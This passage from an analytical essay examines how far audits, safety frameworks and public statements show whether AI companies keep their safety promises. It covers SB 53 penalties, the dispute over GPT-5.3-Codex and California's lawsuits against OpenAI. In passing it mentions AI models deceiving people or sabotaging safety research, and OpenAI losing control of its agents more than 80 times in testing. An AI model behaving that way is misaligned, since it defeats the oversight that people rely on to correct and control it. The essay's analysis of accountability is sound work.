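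A bad result from the lenient auditor is nearly as damaging as one from the strict auditor, since only fairly obvious violations fail a lenient audit. Companies therefore have good reason to hide bad results from either kind. Suppose a company can hire three strict auditors, whose errors are unrelated, and publish only a report that it passed. Almost every keeper would get at least one pass, but so would 49 per cent of the breakers. A published pass would then raise the hospital's estimate to 75 per cent instead of 87. The hospital should ask how many audits the company commissioned as well as what the published one found.

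The important quantity is the ratio between *k* and *b*, which is 4.5 for the strict audit and about 1.4 for the lenient one. The rates themselves are not estimates for real AI audits. A regulator could start to estimate the ratio by sending a second team to repeat a sample of audits, as long as that team had better evidence than the first.

### Are detailed promises evidence of practice?

One could object that the text of a promise always differs at least slightly depending on whether the company keeps it. A company that tests its models can easily describe what the tests involve, how long they take and who signs off on the results, whereas a company that doesn't test has to invent these details. If 50 per cent of companies that keep their promises but only 30 per cent of those that break them wrote a detailed promise, finding one would raise the hospital's estimate of the chance that the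 company keeps its promise from 60 to 71 per cent, a larger increase than it would get from a clean report by the lenient auditor.

The objection is right in principle, and fines strengthen it by discouraging companies from making strict promises they don't expect to keep. But a company can also take the same details from a consultant or a rival's framework. Published scoring criteria make copying easier by showing which details earn points. If companies that break their promises came to write detailed ones as often as companies that keep them, the estimate would fall back to 60 per cent.

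A more detailed framework also contains more commitments that a company can breach, so a careful company that writes one may have more breaches than a less careful company with a vaguer framework.

The study by Wang and colleagues of the White House commitments suggests how little a text can reveal about compliance, because companies that had made the same kinds of commitment differed widely in how far they visibly carried them out. This doesn't refute the objection, which concerns differences in detail, because these companies had largely signed up to common wording. A proper test would be to audit companies with detailed frameworks and companies with vague ones on a practice that both groups promise, such as testing before release. Until someone has done that, a detailed promise is a reason to look more closely at a company and perhaps to think slightly better of it, but it can't replace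 examining the logs.

### "Comply", "audited" and "certified"

Researchers sometimes use "comply" when they have examined something other than compliance. A 2023 Stanford University study assessed whether model providers "comply" with the draft of the EU's AI Act. A draft imposes no obligations, so no provider could comply with it or break it. The study could at most show how close the providers were to meeting requirements that lawmakers might still change. That was useful at the time, but it is not evidence that a company complies with the final Act.

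Companies' own claims need the same care. Developer A could truthfully call itself "independently audited" after an audit that found the late test, because the phrase means only that an audit took place. It could also use the phrase after an outside firm had checked its accounts.

"Certified" is accurate only for whatever the certificate covers, so a developer with a certificate for its management system shouldn't call its models certified.

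A logo on a company's website doesn't prove that its certificate is still valid, so a customer who wants to know should ask the certifier. According to ISO/IEC, the certifier can withdraw a certificate or suspend it, which temporarily restricts it for all or part of its scope. It may do so because the company no longer meets the requirements. But a suspension doesn't prove a breach, because the company may have requested it, or the certifier may have temporarily stopped doing that kind of assessment.

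### Audit-washing

Critics use the term "audit-washing", modelled on "greenwashing", for audits that make a company look accountable while requiring little of it. Such an audit may cover a harmless part of the business, apply criteria that any company would meet, or be done by an auditor who depends on the company's business. The worry that Brundage and colleagues raise about negotiated scopes is a worry about audit-washing. It would also be audit-washing if a developer announced a review by a famous accounting firm that had seen no logs.

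In the hospital's case, a clean report from the lenient audit justifies raising the estimate from 60 to 67 per cent. If the hospital mistook the audit for a strict one, it would believe that there was an 87 per cent chance that the developer keeps its promise, 20 points more than the evidence supports.

Defenders of modest audits can reply that the profession is new, and that auditors who start with organisation charts and board minutes will learn how an AI company works and can ask for logs the following year. This is plausible if someone requires the harder examination. A company that has already received good publicity from a modest audit has little reason of its own to pay for a more demanding one.

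Another reply is that audits can improve a company even when the public learns nothing from them. A friendly auditor who finds Developer A's late test in private may persuade the company to block any release without a test record. This is a good reason to do the audit, but it doesn't justify a misleading announcement about it. In the Gujarat experiment, plants polluted less because the auditors' incentives changed, which is a reason not to expect too much from friendly auditors.

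Indiscriminate accusations of audit-washing can also do harm. Suppose half of all audits are strict and half lenient, and the hospital can't tell which is which. A clean report then raises the hospital's estimate to 76 per cent whichever kind of audit produced it. This gives too little credit to companies that paid for a strict audit and too much to those that chose a lenient one. Over time, fewer companies would pay for strict audits. Auditors can prevent this by publishing their criteria, the records they saw and every material finding, so that readers can tell how strict an audit was.

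### What a false claim can cost under SB 53

A misleading claim about a voluntary promise may harm little more than a company's reputation, but California's SB 53 adds fines. The law defines large frontier developers using the same computing power and revenue thresholds as the Illinois law, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). These developers must publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model.

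The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says that a large developer's report must include the results of its catastrophic risk assessments, the involvement of any outside evaluators and the steps it took to fulfil its framework. A model card with this information is enough. xAI released Grok 4 without such a document before the law took effect. A large developer that released a frontier model without one now could be fined, even if its framework had never promised one.

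California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets out the penalties. A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it:

- fails to publish or submit a required document;
- makes a prohibited statement;
- fails to report a serious incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

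The prohibited statements are those that are materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk, or about how the company implements and complies with its framework. The same analysis describes an exemption for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption covers statements, so it would not excuse a failure to follow the framework.

If Developer A were a large developer, its late test could be one violation. Announcing afterwards that it had tested every model before release could be another, for a combined maximum of $2 million. The penalty section has no rule for counting violations. If a court treated each of the four days as a separate violation, the late test alone could cost up to $4 million.

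The company might defend its announcement by showing that the press office had relied on a release checklist with the wrong date. That defence would be much harder if compliance staff had already told management about the logs. An internal audit can therefore increase a company's legal risk, because managers who have read the report can no longer claim they didn't know. This might tempt a company to avoid an audit, but a court might also find it unreasonable to boast about testing without checking the records.

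Unlike Illinois, California doesn't require an outside audit. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required an audit of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols. The requirement would have started in 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow, according to another analysis for the California State Assembly. Some of the most relevant evidence is also confidential. The California Legislature's digest lists incident reports and assessments of risks from internal use among the documents exempt from the state's public records law. The state receives this information, but outsiders who suspect a breach normally have to rely on what the company publishes.

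### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Fortune). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said this was the company's first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that at this level, OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

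OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It called the wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model has both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy, meaning it can operate independently for extended periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in the company's tests, and that its internal experts agreed.

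The two sides disagree about what the promise means and about what the model can do. Anyone can examine the first question by reading the framework. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read it and wrote that it didn't look ambiguous to him. An auditor would want to fix the meaning of a criterion before looking at the conduct, but OpenAI published its clarification of the promise together with the model whose release it justified. OpenAI may still have meant the same thing all along, and dated internal documents could help show whether it did.

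The second question is harder for outsiders. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led rankings for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion, but it doesn't show that the new model had the kind of autonomy the framework refers to. An auditor with access could examine the substitute tests and the experts' reasoning. But if the framework doesn't define how much autonomy is enough, she would have to supply that part of the criterion herself.

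An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53", which is itself a statement about compliance. If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could argue that it made the statement in good faith, based on a reasonable interpretation. That might be a defence for the statement, but OpenAI would need a different one for the release.

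The Attorney General's office declined to tell Fortune whether it was investigating. The public evidence supports the claim that OpenAI released a model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity without safeguards that critics believe its framework required. That evidence does not establish whether OpenAI complied with SB 53.

### Two lawsuits over broken assurances

A company's safety promises can also matter under laws other than SB 53. In late September 2026, the California Attorney General's office demanded information from OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with Californian law, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, it sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance.

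The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. According to the state, these assurances were misleading, and OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The state compares the company's conduct with its public statements, as an auditor might, but does so as one side in a lawsuit. Internal policies may also go beyond the published framework, in which case an audit against the framework alone would miss a breach of those policies.

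The state needs evidence from inside the company to show that the assurances were false, but the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. An auditor guaranteed access by contract or law could in some respects see more than a state official with a subpoena.

OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are self-reported cases, not confirmed cyberattacks. The number doesn't establish how many promises OpenAI broke, because that depends on what it had promised about each kind of test.

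The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. It would have to prove 400 violations by one defendant to reach the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But it is also asking for court orders that would change how OpenAI works, and for any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could matter much more to the company than the penalties.

According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's lawsuit singled out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to steps OpenAI had taken since the attack, including publishing technical and independent reports. Such reports can show how an incident happened and that the company was willing to let outsiders investigate it. They can settle whether OpenAI had kept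 its assurances only if the investigators measured its conduct against those assurances. No court had ruled on the allegations when the state sued.

Private groups can't sue for a breach of SB 53, but four non-profits brought their own case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the unfair competition law that month. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own warnings at length, including a statement in Anthropic's stock market filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A warning in a company's own filing shows directly that the company knew of the risk, or at least said it did. Published documents are much weaker evidence of whether a company ran its tests.

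OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor frontier models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. If the law required this, an auditor could check whether a company had monitored its models during testing even if the company had not promised to do so in its framework.
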